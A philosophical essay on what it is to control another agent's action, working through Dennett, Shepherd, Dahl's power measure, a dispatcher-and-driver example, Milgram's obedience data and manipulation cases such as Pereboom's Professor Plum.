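# Shared and partial control over other agents, and what it is to be in charge

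## What control is

Control over other agents is a topic in the philosophy of action, which asks what it is to do something rather than have it happen to you. The topic includes two questions that people treat as one in everyday speech: whether one person can control what another does of his own accord, and who is in charge when several people act together. Lawyers, organisation theorists and voting researchers have their own versions of both questions.

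A dispatcher at a delivery firm has a van to send across town by one of four routes: the ring road, the bridge, the tunnel or the high street. She tells the driver to take the bridge, and he does. It is hard to say which of them controlled the drive. She picked the route, and he would presumably have taken the tunnel if she had told him to, but he was at the wheel and could have ignored her. It is easier to say who was in charge. Most people would say the dispatcher, even if the driver had ignored her and taken the high street. So being in charge (holding the position that carries the right to direct a group and the duty to answer for it) seems different from being in control.

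The word "control" can refer to authority over something or to the ability to make it behave as one wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from several fields. In the military definition it quotes, control is a kind of authority that a commander has over the activities of subordinate organisations. The engineering definitions leave out authority and define control as adjusting a thing's input to get the output one wants. A dispatcher, for example, has authority over a driver but may have limited ability to make the drive go as she wants. Philosophers of action have tried to define this ability.

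### Dennett's definition and Shepherd's

The American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett gave a definition of control in his book *Elbow Room* (1984) that many later writers start from. A controls B when A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants B to be in. Control in this sense is a standing ability rather than a record of what happened. It covers only B's normal states, so a motorist controls his car even though he can't make it fly. A must be able to produce any of these states, so someone who can get a thing into only one of its forty states does not control it. A must also have aims, so the moon does not control the tides, although it causes them.

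Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, holds that causation and control are different, and gives remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. A gunner causes the cannonball to land where it does, but can't change its course once it has left the barrel, whereas a drone pilot can keep steering the drone in flight. Dennett argues that all of the pilot's control depends on feedback loops, which provide current information about what each push of the joystick has done.

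Joshua Shepherd starts from a single agent and the agent's own behaviour. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, complained that philosophers invoked special kinds of control (managerial, conscious, rational and so on) without a general account of control, and offered one. Shepherd (2021) refined it in *The Shape of Agency*. The agent has a plan, which is a mental state that sets out a goal and a way of reaching it, and behaviour is controlled when it matches the plan. Since anyone can match a plan once, Shepherd asks how often the agent would match it if the plan stayed the same and the circumstances varied. He says that an agent has control to degree *d* over a goal *G*, across a set of circumstances *C*, if and only if the agent's success rate at *G* across *C* is *d*, *C* is well selected, and a plan containing *G* helps to cause what the agent does in every member of *C*.

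This account of control depends heavily on the set of cases being "well selected". Two cases, one hit and one miss, are too few. The set has to be large enough that further cases barely change the success rate, and whoever picks it has to say which factors stay fixed and which vary. Different sets give different rates, and Shepherd sees no need to average them. Someone who throws darts well in his own pub and badly everywhere else has one rate at home and another away, and neither alone measures his control at darts in general.

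### A thermostat, a lucky hit and a thrown dart

Suppose a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees through a cold night. The person who sets the dial fits Dennett's definition, since she can bring the room to any temperature she wants within the heating's range. Whether the thermostat fits it depends on whether a thermostat wants anything. Dennett thought one could treat the device as wanting a certain temperature and closing its switch to get it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a stricter standard. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so saying what the animal wants identifies something those cases have in common. A simple thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so by Bennett's standard, saying that it wants a certain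 temperature adds nothing to the mechanical explanation.

Shepherd holds that a thing can have control without being an agent. Engineers and biologists attribute control to any system they can model as having goal-states and processes that bring those goals about, such as a thermostat. But a thermostat has no plan that belongs to an agent. Similarly, Shepherd says that processing in a person's early visual system is plausibly controlled, but the person does not exercise that control.

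Shepherd illustrates luck with Frankie, a batter who has never hit a home run and who hits the tee more often than the ball in practice. Frankie shuts his eyes, swings with the intention of hitting a home run, and hits one. His intention caused the swing, and the swing caused the home run he intended. But he would very likely have missed if the pitch had been one mile an hour faster or an inch higher, so his success rate is close to nil. He also lacks control under Dennett's definition, because he can't send the ball wherever he wants.

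The skilled throw is a harder case, and the two definitions treat it differently. Shepherd imagines a player, Bill, who aims at the bullseye in 100 varied circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. On Shepherd's account, Bill has a little control over hitting the bullseye and a good deal over landing near it. Taken literally, Dennett's definition makes control all or nothing, and whether Bill has it depends on how finely one divides up the dart's states. Bill can't put the dart into any chosen small ring whenever he likes, but he can probably choose between the left and right halves of the board. The definition doesn't specify how to divide the states, a gap that a user can fill by saying which states are at issue.

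Shepherd's formula also has a gap. It holds fixed what the controller wants and varies the circumstances, whereas Dennett's definition varies what the controller wants. Suppose the driver takes the bridge every day out of habit and ignores the radio. The dispatcher wants him on the bridge and tells him so, and he takes it in rain, in fog and at rush hour. Under Shepherd's formula, her success rate is perfect. Under Dennett's definition, she has no control over his route, since he would have taken the bridge even if she had said "tunnel", and that is surely the right verdict. Chin and colleagues exclude such cases by not counting goals that would come about without any action, such as the sun rising, which is why humanity does not control the sunrise on their account.

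Shepherd considers a view closer to Dennett's. The philosopher John Bishop held that an agent exercises control only if a different intention would have produced correspondingly different behaviour. Shepherd replies with an agent who can carry out one plan under all sorts of conditions but could not manage even slight variations on it. This agent would struggle if the plan had to change, yet he still seems to exercise control when he carries it out. That may well be true of an agent's control over his own limbs. It isn't true of control over another person, because unless different instructions would produce different behaviour, we can't tell whether an instruction worked or merely coincided with what the other person was going to do anyway. So control over another agent requires the ability to bring that agent into any of a range of states one might want, and to do so in a range of circumstances.

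### Having control, exercising it, and controlling what follows

The dispatcher keeps whatever control she has even when the van is parked in the yard and nobody is talking. To exercise that control, she must act on a plan, and what she does must come close to the plan in the way that normally brings her success. Shepherd includes this last condition because skilled people can also succeed by luck. Suppose a good golfer aims for the middle of the fairway and slices the ball into a tree, but it bounces back to the middle. She has the ability to hit the ball there, but exercising that ability isn't what got it there. A miss also doesn't show that someone lacks the ability. A basketball player who makes nine free throws in ten still has control over her shot when she misses.

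An agent can also control an action without controlling its result. Shepherd retells a case from Donald Davidson in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise sets off a herd of pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man controlled his firing of the rifle but not the death, even though he wanted to kill his enemy. Similarly, the driver may control his turn onto the bridge but not whether he arrives by noon, which depends on the traffic. Conversely, if the dispatcher has six vans and the parcel only has to arrive by evening, she may control whether it arrives while having rather little control over what any one driver does.

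The driver turns the van by turning the wheel, and he turns the wheel by moving his arms. He doesn't move his arms by doing anything else. Moving them is a basic action: an action done directly, and not by doing something else. Deciding is usually another example. Control over things like these is direct, and control that an agent has only by way of controlling something else is indirect, a test Shepherd takes over from Alfred Mele. (Shepherd would rather not define directness through basic action, because he thinks control comes first and helps to explain action. For telling a driver's arms from his van, either definition serves.)

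An agent can have direct control over an action without being certain to succeed. Mele imagines a man, Sol, who has to press one of two keys, each with a randomiser inside that sometimes stops it from going all the way down. Sol has direct control in pressing a key even though no amount of effort can guarantee that it goes all the way down. Control can also be indirect without being poor. Shepherd sees no reason to worry about a few extra steps if the control is the same, though he grants that for human beings more steps usually mean more places to fail.

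One of those steps can be another agent. In an online essay, tsvibt (2022) uses the word "transmission" for the case where X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. If the dispatcher controls the van's route at all, she does it this way. Her own basic actions are the movements of her mouth as she speaks at her desk, and everything after that goes through the driver's control of the van. A steering wheel is also a step between someone's intention and the van's path, but the driver, unlike the wheel, might reconsider.

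### Voluntary action and the ability to do otherwise

The driver contributes voluntary action, which is action that an agent does because he chooses to, and could guide otherwise if he saw reason to. The "because" rules out reflexes and digestion. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) explains this "because" in terms of difference-making. Without the intention to raise an arm, the person would not raise it; with the same intention in other, similar circumstances, the person would raise it again. A knee that jerks under a doctor's hammer meets neither condition, since it jerks whatever the person intends. Being able to guide the action otherwise means that the agent is still steering. For example, the driver who takes the bridge as told would turn off if he saw smoke ahead.

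Threats are a problem for any such definition. Robert Adams proposed, roughly, that something is within a person's voluntary control if he would do it if and only if he tried or chose to. Shepherd objects that this counts a man who hands over his money at gunpoint as acting voluntarily, and adds two conditions: nobody and nothing compels the agent, and no obstacle, such as a phobia, prevents him from forming the plan. Part of the dispute is about what "voluntary" means. The victim chooses to hand over his wallet, and could refuse if he thought it worth the risk, so in a thin sense he acts voluntarily, though under duress. If the robber prised the wallet out of his fingers, he would not be acting voluntarily even in that sense. The thin sense is more useful for a driver and a dispatcher, because it lets us ask how a threat of dismissal affects the driver's choice without assuming he had none.

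"Could guide otherwise" is ambiguous too. The best-known treatment, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), separates guidance control from regulative control. An agent has guidance control over an action when it comes from his own way of deciding, and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Deciding that way, he would recognise good reasons to do something else in an intelligible pattern, and would act on them in at least some cases. Regulative control adds the power to do otherwise in the actual situation.

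In an example from Fischer and Ravizza, Sally is having a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She decides to turn right and does. The instructor does nothing, but if she had started to go any other way, he would have steered the car to the right himself. Sally has guidance control over the car's going right, because she steers it herself for her own reasons. She does not have regulative control over it, because the car would have gone right whatever she did. Fischer and Ravizza argue that guidance control is all the control that moral responsibility requires. Their opponents hold that people are not responsible for what they could not have avoided, and can point out that Sally did have an alternative of a sort, since she could at least have tried to turn left.

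Shepherd finds the same division in talk of what is "up to" someone. On a simple reading, an action is up to an agent if he has enough voluntary control over it. On a robust reading, another option must also have been up to him. Shepherd thinks the simple reading is legitimate, and cites Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who care about something so deeply that they cannot act otherwise. It would be strange to tell such a person that what he did was not up to him.

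A dispatcher with a second set of controls in the van would be in the same position as Sally's instructor. She could let the driver guide the van and still determine where it went. The dispatcher with only a radio has less control, because even when the driver does exactly what she says, he is the one guiding the van and he could still take it somewhere else.

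## How partial control differs from influence

A dispatcher with only a radio can't be sure the driver will take the route she asks for, but what she says still affects where he goes. An agent has influence over something if the agent affects what happens to it, whether or not the effect is the one the agent wanted. Suppose the dispatcher complains about the driver's timekeeping, and he is so annoyed that he misses the turning for the bridge. She has influenced his route, but nobody would say she controlled it.

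The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he makes them turn at a junction where traffic mostly goes straight on. Dahl's rough idea was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

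In *On the People's Terms* (2013), a book about how citizens can control their government, the philosopher Philip Pettit proposes that control is influence that imposes a direction. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, reports his example, which also uses a junction. A man who stands in the middle of the junction waving his hands and causing chaos influences the traffic but does not control it. A police officer who waves his hands in the same spot does control the traffic, because he imposes a pattern on it.

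A pattern isn't enough for control, since a fallen tree can send every car to the left. Somebody has to want the direction. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of the same book, Pettit (2013) requires that citizens' influence push the state in a direction they find acceptable, meaning one they are in fact disposed to accept, whether or not they ought to.

Ingham argues that Pettit's own model of democracy can fail this requirement. In the model, public debate produces some norms that every citizen accepts, and the government may choose any policy that breaks none of them. Suppose there are two citizens and three policies, and the government likes *z* best, then *x*, then *y*. Both citizens accept a norm that rules out *z*, so the government chooses *x*. The second citizen objects, because she also accepts a norm that permits only *y*. She then gives up both of these norms and adopts one that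 permits only *x*. Now the citizens no longer share a norm against *z*, so the government switches to *z*. Her influence over policy works against her, because the government drops *x* as a result of her coming to support it. Ingham proves that under Pettit's model either the government sometimes responds in this perverse way or one citizen's attitudes alone determine policy.

### Dahl's measure

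Dahl turned his rough idea into a number. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does *x* if A performs a certain act, and *p*₂ the probability that B does *x* if A doesn't. A's power over B with respect to *x*, by means of that act, is

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

*M* stands for *Macht*, German for "power". Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance is still one in a hundred, so *M* is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so *M* is 0.98. The same person can therefore have no power over Jones by one means and nearly the maximum by another.

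*M* is 1 if A's act always gets B to do something B would never otherwise do. *M* can also be negative. Suppose a boy would normally stay home on Saturday, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn. Dahl calls this negative power, and admits that people don't ordinarily think of it as power.

Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably in the paper, but *M* measures influence. He says that *M* is independent of A's intent. To calculate it, a researcher has to choose which response to count, and that response need not be the one A wants. For example, the researcher could measure how much more likely Congress is to defeat a bill if the President backs it. A President whose backing makes defeat much more likely would then get a high positive score.

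The two probabilities also have to measure what A's act would change if everything else stayed the same. Dahl describes a company president whose officers comply with every new policy he announces, although the head of the sales department has suggested each policy to him first. Dahl, James March and David Nasatir had a similar problem when they tried to rank 34 United States senators by influence. They had no systematic record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. Dahl pointed out that this method would make a "chameleon", a senator who takes no position beforehand and votes the way he expects the Senate to go, look very influential. A dispatcher could look influential in the same way by watching the van on a tracker and asking for the bridge once the driver has turned towards it.

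### The dispatcher's four requests

Suppose we know how often the driver takes each of the four routes when the dispatcher says nothing, and how often he takes a route when she asks for it.

| Route | Probability if she says nothing | Probability if she asks for it | Difference (*M*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tunnel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ring road | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| High street | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

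The driver is happy to take the bridge or the tunnel if the dispatcher asks. He takes the ring road only half the times she asks, because he thinks it wastes diesel. They once had a row about the high street, so if she asks for that, he takes another route.

When she asks for the high street, she has influence without control. He would otherwise have taken that route one day in ten, and her request makes him avoid it. If she understood this about him, she could ask him to take the high street on a day when a parade has closed it, and be sure that he wouldn't. *M* would still be −0.1, but she would be getting what she wanted. So whether a negative score goes with a lack of control depends on what the person is trying to do.

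If she is equally likely to want each route, her mean success rate over the four requests is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.575. Without a radio, she would get the route she wanted a quarter of the time, because the probabilities in the first column add up to one. So the radio improves her success rate by 0.325, which is also the mean of the four differences.

Success rate and *M* measure different things. If the driver always obeyed, her success rate would be 1 for every route, but *M* would be 0.6 for the bridge and 0.9 for the high street. It would be strange to say she had less control over whether he took the bridge just because he likes it. The success rate for a single route can also mislead, since a driver who takes the bridge every day out of habit gives her a perfect score for the bridge. The average over all four routes avoids this problem because he can't habitually take all four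 at once. If her average is above 0.25, her requests must be making a difference.

### Ways in which control can be partial

Control is partial when it is limited in range, in reliability or in the features of the action it reaches. The dispatcher's range is three of the four routes, since she can't get the driver onto the high street by asking. Her reliability is 0.9 for the bridge and the tunnel but 0.5 for the ring road. The two limits differ because asking twice might help with the ring road but not with the high street.

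The mean of 0.575 combines range and reliability into one score. Dahl doubted that anyone could do this for power in general. He could almost always get ten students to come to a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought any answer to which of them had more power would be arbitrary, because there is no valid way to put the range of responses, the number of people and the change in probability on a single scale. Suppose another dispatcher gets whatever route she asks for 55 percent of the time, including the high street. Her mean is slightly lower, but a firm with most of its customers on the high street would prefer her.

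The figures in the table cover only which route the driver takes, but an action also has a time and a manner. The dispatcher might get the driver onto the bridge nine times in ten and have no effect on when he leaves or how fast he drives. She can give more detailed instructions, but then he has more details to ignore or get wrong.

Some people can prevent an action but can't bring it about. If the dispatcher has the only key to the yard gate, she can keep the van in, but unlocking the gate won't make the driver leave. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) describes a view on which the ability to restrict outcomes is the essence of power. On that view, being able to lock the gate gives her a great deal of power, since locking it rules out all four routes. But how much control the gate gives her depends on the driver. If he is impatient to leave, she can decide whether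 the van stays or goes, but if he is asleep in the cab, it stays whether or not she locks the gate.

### Partial control and shared control

Shared control is control that two or more agents have over the same action or outcome. It can occur without partial control, and partial control can occur without it. For example, a darts player who hits the bullseye 11 times in 100 has only partial control over hitting it but shares that control with no one. The two are easy to confuse because when agents share control, each seems to have only part of it.

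Shared control need not be partial. Suppose a lamp on a staircase has one switch at the top and another at the bottom. The person upstairs and the person downstairs can each have the lamp on or off whenever they like, as long as they don't want different things at the same moment. If one wants to read while the other wants to sleep, neither can rely on getting their way.

People also talk as though control came in shares, like shares in a company, so that if one person has 60 percent, 40 percent must be left for everyone else. On Dahl's measure, the amounts don't have to add up to one. Suppose a safe opens only if Ann and Bob both turn their keys. If Ann is certain to turn hers, then Bob's turning his makes all the difference, and his *M* is 1. By the same reasoning, if Bob is certain to turn his, Ann's *M* is 1. That makes two in total. Now suppose there are two alarm buttons, either of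 which is enough to set off the alarm, and both people are certain to press. Neither press makes any difference given the other, so the total is zero, although between them Ann and Bob decide whether the alarm goes off. (Measures of voting power have to deal with the same problem.)

The dispatcher's mean success rate is 0.575, while the driver's is close to 1 because he can take whichever route he decides on nearly every time. The two rates don't have to sum to 1. If the driver became more willing to do what she asks, her rate would rise without changing his.

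### Whether rational persuasion is control

So far the dispatcher has only made requests. Suppose she tells the driver that a lorry has overturned in the tunnel and that the bridge is clear, and he takes the bridge. This is rational persuasion, because she gets him to act by giving him reasons, which he judges for himself.

One argument for calling persuasion control is that it can be aimed at a particular result and can be reliable, and it may work better than a request. The driver who ignores half of her requests to take the ring road might take it nine times in ten if she explained that every other route had a queue. Dahl doesn't distinguish persuasion from other means. In one of his illustrations, the President's television appeal for higher taxes raises the probability that the Senate votes for them from 0.1 to 0.4. That is an *M* of 0.3, and a threat with the same effect would have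 the same *M*. In Pettit's model of democracy, citizens use argument to give the government its direction.

The argument against calling this control is that the hearer judges the reasons. If the driver had just come through the tunnel and found it empty, he wouldn't believe the dispatcher, and he would go back that way. He takes the bridge because of the lorry, and would have done the same if a stranger had told him about it. If the dispatcher is honest, she also couldn't have persuaded him to take the tunnel that morning, because all the reasons were against it. So she had a large influence on his route but hardly any control over it, since there was only one route she could get him to take.

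I think this second point is the stronger one, but it doesn't apply to all persuasion. Many decisions are close, and someone who knows more than the hearer can often find true things to say on either side. The dispatcher can mention the toll on the bridge to get the driver to take the tunnel, or the fumes in the tunnel to get him to take the bridge. He judges every reason she gives him and still goes where she wants. A liar can do this in even more cases, because he isn't limited to the facts.

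The driver judges the reasons, which shows that he has control over what he does. The dispatcher may also have control over it, since two people can control the same thing. Whether she does depends on whether she could have persuaded him to do something else. One could reply that picking facts to suit one's purpose is manipulation, and that rational persuasion means giving the hearer all the relevant reasons. In that case, rational persuasion gives very little control, because the persuader has to accept whatever the reasons support.

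### Milgram's experiments as a measurement

Figures for both probabilities in Dahl's formula are rare, but the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 supply them for one kind of instruction. In the basic design, described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), forty men from around New Haven came to a laboratory at Yale for what they believed was a study of memory. The experimenter, played by a biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, told each man to act as "teacher" and give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. The shock generator had thirty switches, from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher had to go up one switch with each mistake.

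If a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended. In this version the learner made no spoken protest, but he pounded on the wall at 300 volts, and after 315 volts he made no further sound. Twenty-six of the forty men went all the way to 450 volts.

The usual baseline is a version in which the teacher could hear the learner's voice. As Milgram, in *The Perils of Obedience*, describes it, the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150 and screamed at 285. Twenty-five of forty participants went to 450 volts, although psychiatrists had predicted that about one in a thousand would. (Scientific American gives 26 for this version. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against the original data sheets in the Yale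 archive, and they give 25 for the version with the voice and 26 for the one with the pounding.)

In another version, the experimenter told the teachers that they could choose any shock level on each of thirty trials. The average shock was under 60 volts. Milgram reports that 38 of the 40 participants never went above 150 volts, one went up to 325 and one to 450. This is a fair approximation to what people do if nobody tells them to increase the shocks. On Dahl's measure, then, the experimenter's power to get people to 450 volts was

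*M* = 25/40 − 1/40 = 0.625 − 0.025 = 0.60

With only forty people in each version, the margin of error is about 0.16 either way. The figure is also a group average. It means that about 24 in every 40 people gave the maximum shock on instruction when they would not have chosen to, but we can't infer from it how likely any one of them was to obey. It happens to equal the dispatcher's figure for the tunnel, though taking a tunnel is a much smaller request.

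A high *M* shows influence, and there is also some evidence of control. In a version that Haslam and colleagues list as "conflicting instructions", the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner urged him to continue, and all 20 participants stopped. So the experimenter could get people to continue or stop, as he chose. But he didn't control every aspect of their behavior. Milgram describes participants who obeyed "only slightly", by touching the switches gingerly, giving the briefest shock they could or encouraging the learner.

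His reliability also varied a great deal with the circumstances. Haslam and colleagues give these counts of participants who went to 450 volts:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Teacher reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Baseline, with the learner's voice | 25 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room after telling the teacher to continue | 9 of 40 |
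| Two other teachers, both accomplices, refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |

Across the 21 comparable versions, the rate was 323 out of 740, or 43.6 percent. No single figure describes how much control an experimenter has over a participant because it depends on the circumstances, just as a darts player can have one success rate in his own pub and another everywhere else.

Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2006 with 70 adults and reported the results in *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009). To spare them distress, he stopped at 150 volts, the point at which they first heard the learner protest. He chose that point because 79 percent of Milgram's participants who went past it had continued to the end. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 70 percent of Burger's participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's.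 If 79 percent of those willing in Burger's study had continued to the end, about 55 percent of all his participants would have given the maximum shock. This estimate assumes that they would have continued at the same rate as Milgram's participants in the 1960s. It also gives only *p*₁, the probability with the instruction, so it doesn't yield a new value of *M*.

Researchers who have gone through Milgram's archive have raised two problems with the original figures. First, according to Haslam and colleagues, tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four standard prods in his script. *M* depends on what A does, so the figure of 0.60 is for all the pressure he applied, including what he added to the script.

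The other problem is that many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. Milgram reported that nearly all of the men in his 1963 paper were convinced, and on average they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 out of 14. But Haslam and colleagues point to his own notes, which suggest that participants found some versions hard to take seriously. Doubt wouldn't make the difference between the two versions disappear, since people who could choose their own level mostly kept it low. But it would change what the difference shows, because getting someone to press a switch he suspects is harmless takes much less power than getting him to torture a stranger.

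Psychologists also disagree about whether "obedience" is the right word. Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith argued in 2012 that the participants were followers, who identified with the experimenter and his scientific work and continued because they accepted the cause. (Alexander Haslam is not the Haslam who wrote *Meta-Milgram*.) The three asked social psychologists and students to rate how strongly a teacher in each of 15 versions of the experiment would identify with the experimenter and with the learner, and compared the ratings with how many participants obeyed.

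Some of the participants Milgram quotes fit this account. Morris Braverman, a social worker who laughed helplessly as he gave the last shocks, explained that "in the interest of science, one goes through with it". Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, refused to go beyond 210 volts. When the experimenter told her she had no other choice, she answered that they were there of their own free will. Other evidence fits less well, since many participants protested while they obeyed, and Braverman also said that he was caught in circumstances where he "just couldn't deviate". Haslam and colleagues found eight features of the experiment that independently predicted how many people obeyed, and they think such a varied list challenges any single explanation.

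Both accounts are compatible with an *M* of 0.60, but they imply different ranges of control. If the participants simply obeyed the experimenter, he could probably have got them to do unpleasant things that had no scientific purpose. If they were following a cause, he could have got them to do only what seemed to serve it. Testing this would require giving participants orders that plainly had nothing to do with the research. Milgram's experimenter instead presented every shock as part of a study of learning.

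## Is control over another's voluntary action always shared?

Milgram's experimenter got most people to keep pressing switches, but the people did the pressing. The dispatcher can get the driver onto the bridge nine times in ten, but he does the steering. It looks as though anyone who controls what another person does voluntarily must share that control with the person who does it. There is a short argument for this, in which A is the would-be controller and B is the person who acts:

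1. An action is voluntary only if its agent controls it.
2. If B controls an action, A is not the only one who controls it.
3. So A never has sole control of B's voluntary action.

The conclusion follows, and both premises are nearly true by definition. If B acts voluntarily, he could guide his action differently, so he has at least some control over it. And if B has any control over it, A can't be the only one who controls it.

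The conclusion also doesn't show that A has any control. A shopkeeper in another town lacks sole control over the driver's route because he has no control over it at all. So "always shared" has to mean that if A controls B's voluntary action, B controls it too. A and B don't need equal control. A driver who would follow any instruction short of driving into the river still shares control with the dispatcher, although the dispatcher settles nearly everything a customer would care about.

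### Four meanings of "full control"

Someone who claims to have full control over another person's action could mean any of four things:

- Sole control: no other agent has control over the action.
- Complete control: the controller settles every feature of the action, including whether, when and how it happens.
- Assured control: the controller succeeds whatever the other person would otherwise choose.
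- Final control: no one else can override the controller.

Control can be assured without being final or complete. Suppose the dispatcher has a remote steering unit that overpowers the wheel in the van. Her control over the van's route is assured, because the unit works whatever the driver wants. But her control isn't final if the owner of the firm has another unit that overrides hers, and her control over the journey isn't complete if her unit can't change the van's speed.

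The argument rules out only sole control. It leaves open the possibility that A could settle every detail of B's voluntary action, succeed no matter what B would otherwise have chosen, and be immune from interference. The remote steering unit doesn't prove that this is possible, because it gives the dispatcher control over the van, not over anything the driver does.

### Controlling another person's control

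One could accept that B guides his action but doubt that he controls it, because A may have fixed how he guides it. Suppose a hypnotist gives a driver a strong liking for the bridge. The driver considers the traffic and the toll, heads for the bridge, and would still turn away if he saw smoke. He has guidance control, but the liking that made him choose the bridge came from the hypnotist. If controlling an action requires control over how one decides, the driver doesn't control his driving, even though he seems to be driving voluntarily.

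But nobody meets this requirement. Russell (2010) points out in *Selective Hard Compatibilism* that a person who chooses his own way of deciding must already have some way of deciding to make that choice with. However far back he goes, he reaches one that he didn't choose, and most people acquire theirs as children. If the hypnotised driver lacks control for this reason, so does everyone else. It is better to say that the driver controls his drive and that the hypnotist had some control over how he would use that control.

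That raises a doubt about the other premise. If A controls the action by controlling B's control of it, it isn't obvious that they share control. The driver doesn't share control of the van with the steering wheel, so it's unclear why the dispatcher should share it with a driver who always wants what the dispatcher wants.

Unlike the wheel, the driver has plans of his own. If he decided to go home early, the van would go to his house. He can put it on any route he chooses, and so can she, by telling him. The difference is that her wishes settle his, but not the reverse. This nested control is still shared, though unequally. Someone might prefer to keep the word "shared" for cases like the two switches on the staircase, where neither person's wishes depend on the other's. But the driver's loyalty only affects what he will want, and he could still take the van elsewhere if he wanted to.

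### A threat and a device that moves limbs

A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint acts voluntarily, at least in the thin sense. The robber has a good deal of control, since he could probably get the man to give up his watch or lie face down instead. The robber's control isn't complete, because the man decides which hand to use and how slowly to move. It isn't assured either, because some people refuse. If this man refuses, the robber can shoot him and take the wallet. So the robber may have assured control over who ends up with the wallet, but not over whether the man hands it over.

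Now suppose the robber has fitted the man's arm with a device that contracts the muscles, and uses it to make the arm hold out the wallet. The robber determines every detail of the movement, succeeds no matter what the man wants, and shares control with nobody. But in this case the robber is taking the wallet, using the man's arm as a tool, and the man isn't handing it over.

The answer is less clear if the movement matches what the man intended. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) discusses such a case, published by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke in 1979. A neurophysiologist works out from a person's brain what he intends to do, and decides to produce exactly the motor impulses that will carry it out. The person's arm moves as he intended, and his intention is one of the causes of the movement.

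On the standard theory of action, a movement is an action only if an intention causes it in the right way. Donald Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire to let go caused his hand to open, but in the wrong way, so he didn't let go on purpose. In Peacocke's case, the intention causes the movement in a different wrong way, through another person's decision. John Bishop calls this "heteromesial causal deviance". He argued that the neurophysiologist decides how the body moves, even if his policy is to match its owner's intentions. Buckareff reports wide agreement that the owner does not act.

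Philosophers disagree about whether acting through a second agent always means sharing control with that agent. Buckareff allows that helpers who had pledged always to further someone's aims, whatever their own wishes, would be more like a reliable prosthesis. The helpers and the person they helped would then share responsibility for what that person did.

### A device that implants a decision

A device could also act earlier, on the decision instead of the limb. In Derk Pereboom's best-known example, Professor Plum is wondering whether to murder Ms White. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that this will guarantee that he decides to kill her. If they had not pressed it, he would not have killed her. Pereboom stipulates that Plum still responds to reasons, can grasp moral reasons, and wants to be moved by the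 desires that move him.

Pereboom thinks that Plum acts but isn't morally responsible. He then describes three more Plums. Neuroscientists created the first and programmed him to reason selfishly, a strict upbringing made the second selfish, and the third is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, where earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Pereboom argues that no difference between neighbouring cases could make one Plum responsible and the next not. He concludes that if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible.

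Buckareff rejects the first step because he thinks the manipulated Plum doesn't decide anything. He holds that an exercise of agency has to begin with an intention that the agent acquires in response to reasons, and that the agent himself has to guide the process until he has carried out the intention. Plum meets the first condition, since he intends to make up his mind about Ms White. But the neuroscientists guide the process by fixing how much weight he gives to his selfish reasons. Buckareff compares this to Peacocke's case, with a decision in place of an arm movement. If he is right, the neuroscientists have sole control over the outcome of Plum's deliberation, but that outcome isn't a voluntary action.

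An obvious objection is that the neuroscientists contribute only one cause among many, and Plum's own reasoning supplies the others. Buckareff replies that the neuroscientists prevent Plum from deciding otherwise. Pereboom points out that ordinary events, such as hearing that the home team lost, also make people more selfish for a while, and nobody thinks a disappointed fan has stopped making decisions. Buckareff answers that the fan is responding to something in his surroundings, and that no one is using the bad news to guarantee a particular result.

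This answer depends heavily on another agent manipulating Plum. Pereboom imagines a machine that does the same thing to Plum but came into existence by chance. Buckareff's account extends to machines that carry out their designers' intentions, but it's unclear why a machine without a designer would take Plum's agency away. If it wouldn't, two Plums could have the same thoughts in the same order while only one of them made a decision. Buckareff can accept this, because he thinks the kind of process it is depends on whose powers are at work in it. People who judge whether Plum is deciding by what happens inside him will find this hard to believe.

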